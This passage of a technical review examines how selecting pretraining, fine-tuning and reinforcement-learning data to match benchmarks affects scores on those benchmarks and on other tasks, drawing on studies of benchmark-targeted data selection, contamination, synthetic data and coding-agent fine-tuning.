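The unfiltered model is a better reference point, because its data went through only light cleaning. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, it and the Core-targeted model both score 44.2 on Noncore. On Nemotron-CC, the unfiltered model scores 45.0 and the Core-targeted model scores 3.5 points higher, a smaller gain than a general-purpose filter produced. Targeting Core therefore didn't reduce the Noncore average in either pool.

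The transfer ratios from these figures vary with the training dataset. All the models start from random weights, so the ratios have to use the unfiltered model as the base model. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting Core gives a ratio of 0 (3.2 points gained on Core, none on Noncore), while targeting Noncore, the broader target, gives 0.77 (2.2 points on Noncore, 1.7 on Core). On Nemotron-CC the order reverses, with ratios of 1.35 for Core and 0.30 for Noncore. Each target's benchmark is also the other's outside test, so the two ratios can't be compared directly.

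Comparing two models on the same outside test is safer. On Noncore, DCLM-Baseline leads the Core-targeted data by 2.1 points in one pool, and the same method leads by 1.9 points in the other. These gaps are probably the best available estimate of how much targeting ten benchmarks lowers scores on other tasks, compared with broad filtering at equal compute, though the link between DCLM-Baseline and Noncore may inflate them. The team reported noise only for the Core benchmarks, whose average had a standard deviation of 0.24 across ten shorter runs. If Noncore is about as noisy, the two-point leads are real, but the 0.1-point difference between Noncore-targeted data and DCLM-Baseline is within the noise.

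The effect of targeting Core also varies by subject. Fifteen of the 39 Noncore benchmarks test arithmetic, logic and other symbolic problems, which Core barely covers. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, targeting Core lowered the average for this group from 22.5 to 20.8 compared with unfiltered data, while the other four groups rose by between 0.3 and 3.5 points. On Nemotron-CC, targeting Core raised the symbolic group from 22.7 to 25.5, but the DCLM-Baseline method reached 28.7. In both pools, Core-targeted data falls furthest behind DCLM-Baseline on the symbolic group. This fits the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues, in which training helps with a new task only if it covers the features the task needs.

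### Targeting one benchmark at a time

Ten benchmarks are a fairly broad target, but the Apple team also tested narrower ones. They built a separate dataset for each Core benchmark from DCLM-RefinedWeb and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from each dataset. The model trained on data selected for MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU, while the model trained on data selected for PIQA scored 27.0 on MMLU.

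Targeting PIQA failed to help on MMLU, but it didn't ruin the model's performance there, since the unfiltered model of the same size scored only 27.4. Guessing gives 25 because each question has four options. Subtracting the unfiltered model's scores across the whole table shows clearer harm.

| Targeted benchmark | Change on that benchmark | Average change on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +25.6 | −1.9 |
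| TriviaQA | +15.1 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | +12.4 | +0.9 |
| ARC-Easy | +8.8 | +1.3 |
| WebQuestions | +7.8 | −3.3 |
| HellaSwag | +5.4 | −2.8 |
| PIQA | +4.4 | −3.3 |
| LAMBADA | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| WinoGrande | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| SciQ | +1.9 | +1.5 |

Average transfer is negative for six of the ten targets, and some individual losses are much larger than the averages. Targeting HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, lowered the TriviaQA score from 33.7 to 15.6. Targeting the science questions in SciQ raised the score on the harder science questions in ARC-Challenge from 39.0 to 51.2. But it lowered the score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, from 71.2 to 57.9. Scores rose mostly on tasks similar to the target and fell mostly on tasks that need a different kind of text.

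These models were trained from scratch on less of the text that teaches the abilities they lack, so they failed to learn those abilities rather than losing them. This fits the account in which abilities compete for a limited training budget. A later stage of training could presumably teach the missing abilities, but the team didn't test that.

None of the ten narrow datasets produced a better general model than broad filtering. The best of the ten models, trained on data selected for TriviaQA, averaged 58.7 across Core, compared with 61.0 for a model of the same size trained for the same length on DCLM-Baseline. Selecting data for all ten benchmarks together gave an average of 62.3.

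### More targets

If targeting too few benchmarks causes the poor transfer, targeting more should improve it. The team tested this by selecting the same amount of data to match 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or all 39 Noncore benchmarks, then scoring each model on Core. Core scores barely changed between one and five targets, then rose steadily. The pattern held for two random orderings of the benchmarks and in both pools.

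When data was selected to match all 39 targets, the DCLM-RefinedWeb model averaged 60.9 on Core, compared with 56.0 for unfiltered data and 61.0 for DCLM-Baseline, which uses a respected general-purpose filter. This is the study's cleanest evidence about transfer, because the team did not use Core results to adjust the selection. Selecting data to match some benchmarks can raise scores on others by nearly five points, about as much as this filter does.

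The number of targets may be only part of the explanation, because a longer list is also more likely to include tasks that closely resemble the Core tasks. OpenBookQA, one of the 39, contains elementary science questions much like those in ARC, and another consists of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which resemble those in TriviaQA. Removing such tasks from the list would show how much breadth contributes by itself.

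The team also used BETR to match whole collections of text instead of benchmarks, and the results complicate the case for breadth. Matching a set of generated school maths problems gave a Core average of 60.4, almost as high as matching the 39 benchmarks, even though the problems are a very narrow target. Matching computer code from GitHub gave 52.3, well below unfiltered data. Combining all six collections gave 59.6, slightly worse than the maths problems alone. Perhaps pages that resemble worked problems are useful whatever their subject, and the style of a target matters as well as its range.

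The way a developer combines several target benchmarks also affects the results. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) re-ran BETR with 1.2-billion-parameter models and 30 billion tokens. When the researchers trained a separate model for each of six benchmarks, scores on the targeted benchmarks averaged 3.9 points above random selection. When they chose a sixth of the data for each benchmark and trained one model on the mixture, it scored 0.5 points below random selection. Their own method, which matches documents by the neurons they activate in an existing model, gained 3.6 points with the same kind of mixture. The Apple team avoided the problem by ranking documents against all the benchmarks at once. The re-run did not test any benchmarks outside the target set, so it shows only that a poor way of combining targets can fail even on the targeted benchmarks.

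### Stricter filters and larger models

A stricter filter applies more optimisation pressure because it makes the training data more like the benchmark. The Apple team kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC and found that the best share grew with compute. Keeping 3% worked best below about 10^21 FLOPs and 10% worked best around 10^22. According to the fitted curves, 30% is best beyond 10^23. Their formula makes the best share proportional to compute to the power 0.25, so it grows about 1.8 times when compute grows tenfold. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, it grew about 1.4 times for the same increase in compute.

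The team hopes that lighter filtering combined with diverse targets could resolve the conflict between specialisation and generality in large models. That may be right, but they judged the best share of data to keep by the Core score, which was also the target. The result therefore shows that a large model can do better even on the targeted benchmarks with more varied data, but not how the strictness of filtering affects anything else. Developers of large models may have to filter lightly anyway, since the top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens and the team says production models use over 15 trillion.

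In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how selecting data to match certain benchmarks affects smaller models' scores on both those benchmarks and others. Their filter uses only word frequencies and discards the documents whose vocabulary fits the target benchmarks least. They targeted seven benchmarks and kept 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the documents in each of two collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. For each selection, they trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens and tested them on the seven target benchmarks and four others.

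On DCLM, accuracy on the seven target benchmarks rose each time the filter got stricter. The average for the other four fluctuated around the score from unfiltered data, with no trend. Stricter filtering therefore widened the gap between the two groups, while transfer stayed close to zero. The other four weren't especially different from the targets, since their vocabulary overlaps with that of the targets about as much as the targets' vocabularies overlap with one another.

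Results were similar on FineWeb-Edu, which already favours educational pages. Keeping the best-matching 20% raised the targeted average from 59.1 to 61.9 and the outside average from 42.6 to 43.4, but the outside gain was smaller than the variation between runs. With 3.3-billion-parameter models, the targeted average rose from 62.8 to 64.6 and the outside average from 44.9 to 45.6. At that size, selection may help slightly on the outside benchmarks, but much less than on the targeted ones.

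Other selection methods did worse on benchmarks they did not target. DSIR is an older method that selects data by matching short sequences of words. With the same seven targets on FineWeb-Edu, it raised the smaller model's average on the targeted benchmarks by 1.0 point but lowered its average on the others by 1.5. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the drop on LAMBADA to a bias in how DSIR scores documents of different lengths. Such a side effect is easy to mistake for an unavoidable result of targeting benchmarks.

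They also re-ran BETR, which again raised the targeted scores and lowered the outside average. This is worse than Apple's result, where the wider average held level or rose, but it comes from smaller models and only four outside tests. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that targeted selection improves scores on the targeted tests more than on others. Whether wider ability falls, stays level or rises a little seems to depend on the selection method, the data pool and the outside tests chosen.

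All of these scores come from models tested straight after pretraining. The Apple team didn't check whether the differences persist after the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that nearly all commercial models go through.

### Repetition and simplified text as stand-ins

Researchers can also look for signs of narrow training in a model's weights. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 0.6 billion parameters on about 1.2 trillion tokens each. The first was trained on a broad, deduplicated mixture throughout. The second was trained on the same data, but its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) stayed high instead of falling.

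The other two models were trained on narrower data for the first half of training and on the broad mixture for the second. For one, the researchers kept a random tenth of the first-half data and repeated it ten times. For the other, a language model rewrote the first-half prose in simpler words and converted all the first-half code to JavaScript.

Zou and colleagues describe the two kinds of narrow data as simplified stand-ins for benchmark-focused data collection, which may repeat a few patterns and remove unusual ones. But neither kind targets a benchmark. A random tenth of a broad mixture covers roughly the same subjects as the whole, and the rewriting instructions left exercises, the material most like a benchmark, unchanged. The experiment therefore tests the effects of repetition and loss of variety, which might also occur in training unrelated to benchmarks.

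For each weight matrix, the researchers calculated an exponent, α, that summarises how its strength is spread across directions. Earlier work associates values between 2 and 6 with well-trained networks. The table gives the percentage of matrices in that range. The narrow data ended at about step 36,000.

| Training | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 72,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | 81.7 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
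| Broad data, high learning rate | 57.6 | 57.6 | 61.2 |
| Repeated data first | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.3 |
| Simplified data first | 77.2 | 78.1 | 77.2 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that models recover from repetition, while early loss of variety has a lasting effect. The final difference between the broad and simplified runs is 1.4 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a total of 224 matrices, seven in each of the 32 layers, so the lasting effect on this measure amounts to three matrices. The learning rate made a difference more than ten times as large. The deeper layers provide some further support for the conclusion, since the simplified run has more irregular values there in part of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words.

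More importantly, the paper gives no task scores for the four models. Its abstract states that benchmark-aligned data improves narrow scores while limiting broader development, but this experiment did not measure either effect. Its benchmark results come from released models, which differ in many other ways, and from a separate experiment on image-and-text training.

In that separate experiment, the researchers removed duplicated instructions from the training data. Scores improved in four of five groups of benchmarks, but the share of matrices with α in the supposedly healthy range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. When the paper reports both benchmark scores and α for a controlled change in the data, one usually improves while the other worsens, so α is a poor substitute for testing the model on new tasks.

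## Fine-tuning experiments with benchmark-like examples

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. A few hundred examples and a few hours on one machine can move a benchmark score by 20 points. Researchers can therefore choose exactly which benchmark-like examples a model sees, then test it on tasks that are more or less similar to them. The most similar tests use other questions from the same benchmark, less similar ones put the same problems in a new setting, and the least similar involve different kinds of work.

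### Test questions in other words

Searching training data for strings of words from test questions finds copied questions but misses reworded ones, which can teach a model the same thing. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that checks whether two lists share an element. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data includes a request for all the elements that two lists have in common, and a model that can find those elements can also tell whether there are any.

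The team could look for such pairs because Olmo 3's training data is public. They embedded all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, took the texts closest to each test item, and had a language model judge which ones were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems they used from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The CodeForces figure is probably an underestimate, since they didn't search most of the pretraining data and the judge missed some pairs that the researchers had marked as duplicates. The best of the filters that AI companies describe in their model reports removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

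But this definition of a duplicate is broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs that the team classified, and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems have different statements and share only an algorithm. One pair matches a test question about counting zeros and ones in a string with a standard programming-course exercise, finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. A student who solved the test question by applying what they learned from that exercise would get credit for it. The prevalence figures therefore include ordinary practice problems as well as leaked questions.

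*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a filter that checks for paraphrases and translations as well as copies. The filter removed 20,671 post-training samples (about 0.09% of the total) that matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. This is far less overlap than Spiesberger and colleagues found, but the benchmarks and data differed. Besides honest reporting, the Nemotron team also had reason to filter because leaked questions can mislead developers who choose checkpoints by benchmark score.

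### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked solutions that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate.

MuSR, the first benchmark, contains long murder mysteries, each generated from a tree of facts about two suspects. For the reworded versions, the team generated new stories from the same trees or changed facts that don't affect the answer. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles in which, for example, each house has a different colour, pet and drink. MuSR's related benchmark was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. ZebraLogic's was ARC-Challenge, and MBPP's was HumanEval, which, like MBPP, is a set of short Python problems.

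| Benchmark | Training examples | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New stories, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
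| | Reworded, with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on mysteries it had never seen, as much as on those it had trained on. Memorising culprits can't explain that, so it must have learned something about how to handle this kind of mystery. But its TrueDetective score didn't change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, where a model improves on unseen examples from the same benchmark but not on similar benchmarks.

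The evidence that the gain stops there is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Random guessing scores about 24% on TrueDetective, so the model could hardly do those puzzles before or after training, and a modest improvement in detective reasoning might not show in the scores. Scores on six other benchmarks, covering science questions, reading and common sense, changed by less than 1.5 points, so the training did little damage elsewhere.

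Part of the MuSR gain may also come from the teacher. Models taught by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6 on MuSR, reached about 86 in one set of runs, while those taught by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0, reached about 82. Fine-tuning on the existing training texts most similar to MuSR raised the score to 68.6 at best, so similarity of topic isn't enough to produce the full gain. But the results don't include a model that learned from the same teacher on unrelated puzzles, so it's unclear how many of the 20 points depend on MuSR-like examples.

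The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Training on exact copies raised scores on both halves, paraphrases had almost no effect, and a version that combined paraphrasing with shuffled clues and new categories lowered scores by more than 8 points. The researchers suspect that the combined changes made the examples too different from the test. They also found that Olmo 3's original reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. The model had therefore already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles.

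Other experiments may have the same problem with their starting models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by letting them keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. One, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then produced other test questions word for word, with their answers. Over many runs it reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, while two of the other models stayed below 10% on both. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four to last. The lower score understates the model's ability, because it could presumably have solved some of the leaked items anyway. Still, anyone who fine-tuned this model on GSM8K-like problems would measure a misleadingly small gain.

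MBPP is the exception to the pattern of shallow generalisation. Training on exact copies of its problems mostly improved scores on those same problems, which is consistent with memorisation. Training on reworded versions improved those scores less, but it raised scores on the other half of MBPP by 7.2 points and on HumanEval by 11.7, a transfer ratio of 1.6. Both benchmarks ask for short Python functions and arguably belong to one task family, so some transfer is unsurprising, but exact copies produced none. The reworded set contained several versions of each problem, with different solutions and comments that explained the code, and either the variety or the explanations could explain the difference. The size of the HumanEval rise is uncertain because the benchmark has only 164 problems, which gives each score in the comparison a standard error of nearly 4 points.

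### A more realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment in which duplicates made up a small part of a general mixture, because no developer fine-tunes a commercial model only on duplicates of a single benchmark. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples from Olmo 3's data and replaced 500 of them with reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 originals. They estimate that duplicates of a given MBPP problem occur naturally at the same rate of four in 10,000. They trained three base models on this mixture, on the same mixture without the replacements, and on a version with exact copies.

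This is also a controlled comparison of targeted and broad training, although the team doesn't present it that way. The models start from the same weights and see the same number of examples, but 5% of one training mixture matches a benchmark. The table gives their scores after ten passes through the data, measured on the half of MuSR that had no duplicates in training.

| Base model | Before training | General mixture | With reworded items | With exact copies |
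|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The reworded items added 10 or 11 points to the gain from the general mixture. For the two Qwen models, however, the general mixture alone produced more than 40% of the total gain, though it contained nothing like MuSR. Without that comparison, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the reworded items.

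The Olmo result is the least secure. After five passes, the models trained on its two mixtures scored almost the same on these mysteries, and part of the later difference came from the general-mixture model getting worse. The benchmark's 5% share of the data is also less realistic than it sounds. Each mystery has a realistic number of duplicates, but the 5% figure rests on the assumption that every mystery in half the benchmark has them.

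The outside test was again TrueDetective. Olmo 3's score stayed near chance whichever mixture it trained on, while Qwen3 improved modestly with the reworded items. So the experiment compares the right models, but its outside test isn't good enough to show whether the 5% of targeted data reduced the models' broader ability.

Contamination earlier in training may matter less. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* pretrained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on data that repeated test examples as many as 144 times. Even that much repetition could be forgotten if the models trained on more than five times the data recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate the most efficient amount of data for a model's size. Many recent models train on more than that. Duplicates in fine-tuning data come near the end of training, so little further data follows to overwrite them.

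### The same solution in a new setting

Synthetic training data can resemble a benchmark without copying its test questions. For example, Olmo 3 trained on variants of MATH practice problems. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues compared training on such data with training on the test set itself, using models of several sizes.

The Inflation Score measures how much the extra data widens the gap between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and its accuracy on held-out questions that require the same level of ability. It compares two models that differ only in whether they trained on the extra data. Suppose the model without the extra data scores 60 on the benchmark and 58 on the held-out questions, and the model with it scores 75 and 63. The gap grows from 2 points to 12, so the inflation is 10 points.

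The Inflation Score uses the same subtraction as the transfer gap (15 points gained on the benchmark, minus 5 elsewhere), but its outside questions are much more similar to the benchmark. A model that improves on SWE-bench but not on history questions may simply have learned to repair software. A high Inflation Score is a more serious sign that a benchmark score is misleading, because the model has improved less on questions that should be no harder for it. Comparing the model with a second one also removes any initial difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

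Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on benchmark-like synthetic data could inflate scores as much as training directly on the test set. A developer can therefore exclude every test question from the training data and still get a score as misleading as if the model had trained on them.

To find out what such models had learned, the team wrote Factory-GSM, a version of GSM8K that keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting. A problem about a baker selling trays of rolls might become one about a machine filling boxes with bolts, with the same calculations in the same order. Models trained on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on it. The team concludes that the models had learned shortcuts tied to the benchmark rather than a robust way of reasoning.

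In MuSR, by contrast, the gain carried over fully to new mysteries. Those mysteries came from the same generator as the training examples and shared their style, whereas Factory-GSM changed the setting. We would expect both results from a model that has adapted to a benchmark's style as well as its reasoning.

A drop in scores on rewritten questions needs a baseline, however, because the rewritten questions may be harder for every model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on modified versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Overfitting may well explain much of this, but neither agent has a baseline counterpart trained without coding benchmarks in mind, so the drops could also come from the modified tasks being harder.

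A gain on a benchmark also doesn't prove that the training data resembled it. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on text it had generated without a prompt. Its GSM8K score rose sharply, then drifted back towards where it started. To test whether a chance resemblance to GSM8K explained the gain, the team split the text in two by similarity to the test questions and trained a separate model on each part. The two learning curves were nearly identical. LLaMA-3.2-1B gained nothing on GSM8K when trained on its own text in the same way, and the team argues that the training brought out abilities Qwen already had.

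This is consistent with Thankaraj and colleagues' findings, because even the "more similar" part was mostly unlike GSM8K. But it suggests that similarity of content poorly predicts the effect of training data. Spiesberger and colleagues' results also suggest this, since training on the existing texts most similar to their benchmarks, excluding duplicates, produced no substantial gains.

Gradient similarity may be a better way to detect specialisation. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights, so two texts with little in common on the surface can still have similar gradients if the model learns the same thing from them. Thankaraj and colleagues found that comparing gradients detected specialisation better than comparing embeddings, though still imperfectly. They also audited 46 open-weight models and saw patterns similar to those in their controlled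 experiments. Such an audit can reveal inflated scores more easily than it can establish their cause, because there is rarely a version of a released model trained without the suspect data for comparison.

### From repairing issues to other coding work

Shibaev and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on SWE-bench-style issue repair transfers to less similar tasks, using their three Django tasks and LiveCodeBench. The table gives each tuned model's change from its base model, in percentage points.

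| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands-LM-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
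| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

The damage is less general than the 18 falls in 28 comparisons suggest. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands-LM-32B sometimes ignored the required answer format. Without those two models, scores fell in 11 comparisons and rose in nine, roughly as expected if the training had no effect on other tasks. The results varied more by test. All five remaining models improved at writing methods, while four got worse at both completing and repairing them. But three of the five share a base model that the team tested only once, and with 359 problems per Django test, each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. An unusually good or bad result for that base model would shift all three comparisons together.

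Shibaev and colleagues found that the tuned models answered 43.1% of problems correctly across the Django tests, compared with 52.4% for their base models. In 47.2% of the cases where a base model was right and its tuned version was wrong, the testing program could not read or run the output because of its format. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for instance, wrapped its code in the tags it had learned to use inside its agent software. The remaining 52.8% were real coding errors.

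The agent software also affects how well training appears to transfer. The team gave the method-writing task to both SWE-agent models and their base models inside the SWE-agent software, with a limit of ten steps. The smaller tuned model solved 24.5% and its base model none, while the larger tuned model solved 39.6% and its base model 8.6%. Training on issue repair thus greatly improved results on a task it had not targeted, but the larger base model solved 64.1% when it was simply given the file and asked for the method. The training had mainly taught the models to work inside the agent software, and that skill carried over to a new task in the same software.

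This probably also explains part of the SWE-bench gains. The larger base model scores only 7.0 on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps more because it hasn't been trained to use the tools than because it can't repair code. Giving the base model some training with the tools before testing it, as Hardt proposes, would help distinguish these explanations.

DeepSWE-Preview is the only model that improved on most of the outside tests. It was trained with reinforcement learning, but that may not explain the improvement. It also has a different base model, Qwen3-32B, which started at 23.0 on SWE-bench Verified, and three of its four changes are under one point.

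The team's fine-tuning experiments avoid some of these problems because the same people trained and tested every model. They tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models separately on writing, completing and repairing Django methods, using 3,180 training examples and keeping related classes out of the test set. The last column shows the average score on LiveCodeBench and the two Django tasks the model wasn't tuned on.

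| Base model | Trained task | Change on that task | Average change on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Writing | +7.0 | −5.1 |
| | Completion | +14.5 | −7.9 |
| | Repair | +8.9 | −0.3 |
| 7B | Writing | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| | Completion | +13.1 | −16.6 |
| | Repair | +23.1 | +0.9 |

All six models improved on the task they were trained on, but 13 of their 18 scores on other tasks fell. Training on repair left the other scores roughly level on average and raised method-writing scores at both model sizes, by 5.0 and 2.8 points. Training on completion lowered repair scores by 22.8 points in the larger model and 16.4 in the smaller. The team attributes the smaller completion-trained model's low scores to overfitting to the output format. Repair may transfer better because the model must read a whole file, find the fault and write a complete method, which includes much of what the writing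 task involves.

### Training on many tasks

In older research on broad fine-tuning, from 2021, Google researchers trained a 137-billion-parameter model called FLAN on more than 60 language datasets, rewritten as instructions such as "translate this sentence". They grouped the datasets by type of task and tested each type on a model fine-tuned only on the others. FLAN did much better on the held-out types than the same model without this fine-tuning, and its scores generally improved as the researchers added more types to the training. But in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training made performance on held-out tasks worse. The researchers suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity, which resembles the account in which abilities compete.

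T0, released the same year, showed that 11 billion parameters could be enough with a different design. It matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on nine of 11 datasets from task types left out of T0's training. Training with several differently worded instructions for each dataset also helped.

The clearest evidence on how the number of training tasks affects transfer comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 paper that introduced a collection of more than 1,600 tasks in 76 categories. It trained models on different numbers of tasks and tested them on held-out categories. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by roughly the same amount. A model with 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks did about as well as one with 3 billion trained on 128. More examples of each task stopped helping after about 64, while more tasks continued to help, as the theory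 of task diversity would predict.

Some of these gains came simply from learning to follow instructions. Base models in 2021 often didn't treat an instruction as something to carry out, and might instead continue it with more text of the same kind. A model that learns to follow instructions will improve on almost every task that begins with one, just as the SWE-agent models improved on a new task inside familiar software. Current models can already follow instructions, so adding more tasks to their training may help less.

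Newer experiments provide some evidence on this, mostly from their control groups. Training on Spiesberger and colleagues' general mixture raised the Qwen models' scores on unseen mysteries by about 8 points. But when Alemohammad and colleagues fine-tuned their small Qwen model on a general multilingual collection as a baseline, its scores stayed flat or fell on GSM8K and dropped steadily on HumanEval. That collection was ordinary text, not worked tasks, so covering a broad range of subjects doesn't seem to be enough on its own to improve performance on new tasks.

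The many-task studies compared narrow and broad training from the same base model, but their small sets of tasks weren't chosen to raise a particular benchmark score. The targeted studies show that large benchmark gains often leave other tasks unimproved, but few of them also train a model on a broad mixture with the same budget. Shibaev and colleagues already had the data for a small version of this comparison. Their three Django datasets use the same methods in the same format of instruction and answer, and tuning a model on a third of each would have taken no more compute than any of the six models they trained.

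## Reinforcement learning experiments on one kind of task and on many

Benchmarks influence reinforcement learning mainly through the choice of practice problems, so it matters which problems researchers have studied. Most open research has used maths, because a program can easily check a numerical answer. There is now plenty of evidence on how maths-trained models perform on other tasks, but much less on what the same models would have gained from training on a wider mix of problems.

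### The same maths problems taught in different ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems in three separate runs. One run used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other two used imitation (supervised fine-tuning), training the model on a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. The larger model produced one set of solutions in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the other in its ordinary mode. The table gives the scores before and after training.

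| Benchmark | Base model | Imitation (thinking) | Imitation (ordinary) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
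| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on maths alone raised scores on all eight tests outside maths. Each imitation model scored worse on six of them, even though the thinking version improved nearly as much in maths as the reinforcement learning model. The paper reports that the reinforcement learning model averaged 60.0 on the four other reasoning tests (GPQA to HeadQA), but the model's four scores average 51.0, so the individual scores are safer to use.

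To compare models, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. For each benchmark, they divide the change in score by the base model's score, so a rise from 20 to 30 counts as a gain of 50%. They average these relative gains within a group of benchmarks and compare the result with maths:

index = 100 × average relative gain on the outside group / average relative gain in maths

This index is the transfer ratio calculated with relative gains instead of points, and it becomes misleading when the starting score or the maths gain is small. On other reasoning tasks, the ordinary imitation model has an index of +741.5 and the reinforcement learning model only +79.6, even though the reinforcement learning model does better on three of the four tests. The imitation model's index is so high because its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548%, while its relative gain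 in maths was only 18%. Without ACPBench, the index is about −25 for this model, 0 for the thinking imitation model and +15 for the reinforcement learning model.

ACPBench is probably weak evidence about transfer here. The base model scored 10.7, less than guessing usually would on a multiple-choice test, so it may often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. All three kinds of training raised the score to between 65 and 70. The reinforcement learning model gained an average of 9.5 points on the other three reasoning tests and 7.6 on the four non-reasoning tests, compared with 26.2 in maths. Even in this favourable case, the transfer ratio is about a third and the gap is 17 to 19 points.

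Style may partly explain the imitation models' losses. Huan and colleagues asked one of them to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. It produced over 3,000 tokens of circular deliberation about the instructions and never wrote the email. The finished Qwen3-14B model, which can answer in ordinary or thinking mode, shows how much such deliberation can lower scores. The same weights score 90.5 on IFEval and 70.7 on HaluEval in ordinary mode, but 42.9 and 5.5 in thinking mode.

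That can't explain the losses of the ordinary imitation model, whose examples contained no such deliberation. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was 50 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning. Higher rates are normal for imitation, but the study includes no imitation run at a lower rate, so it's unclear how much of the damage the higher rate caused.

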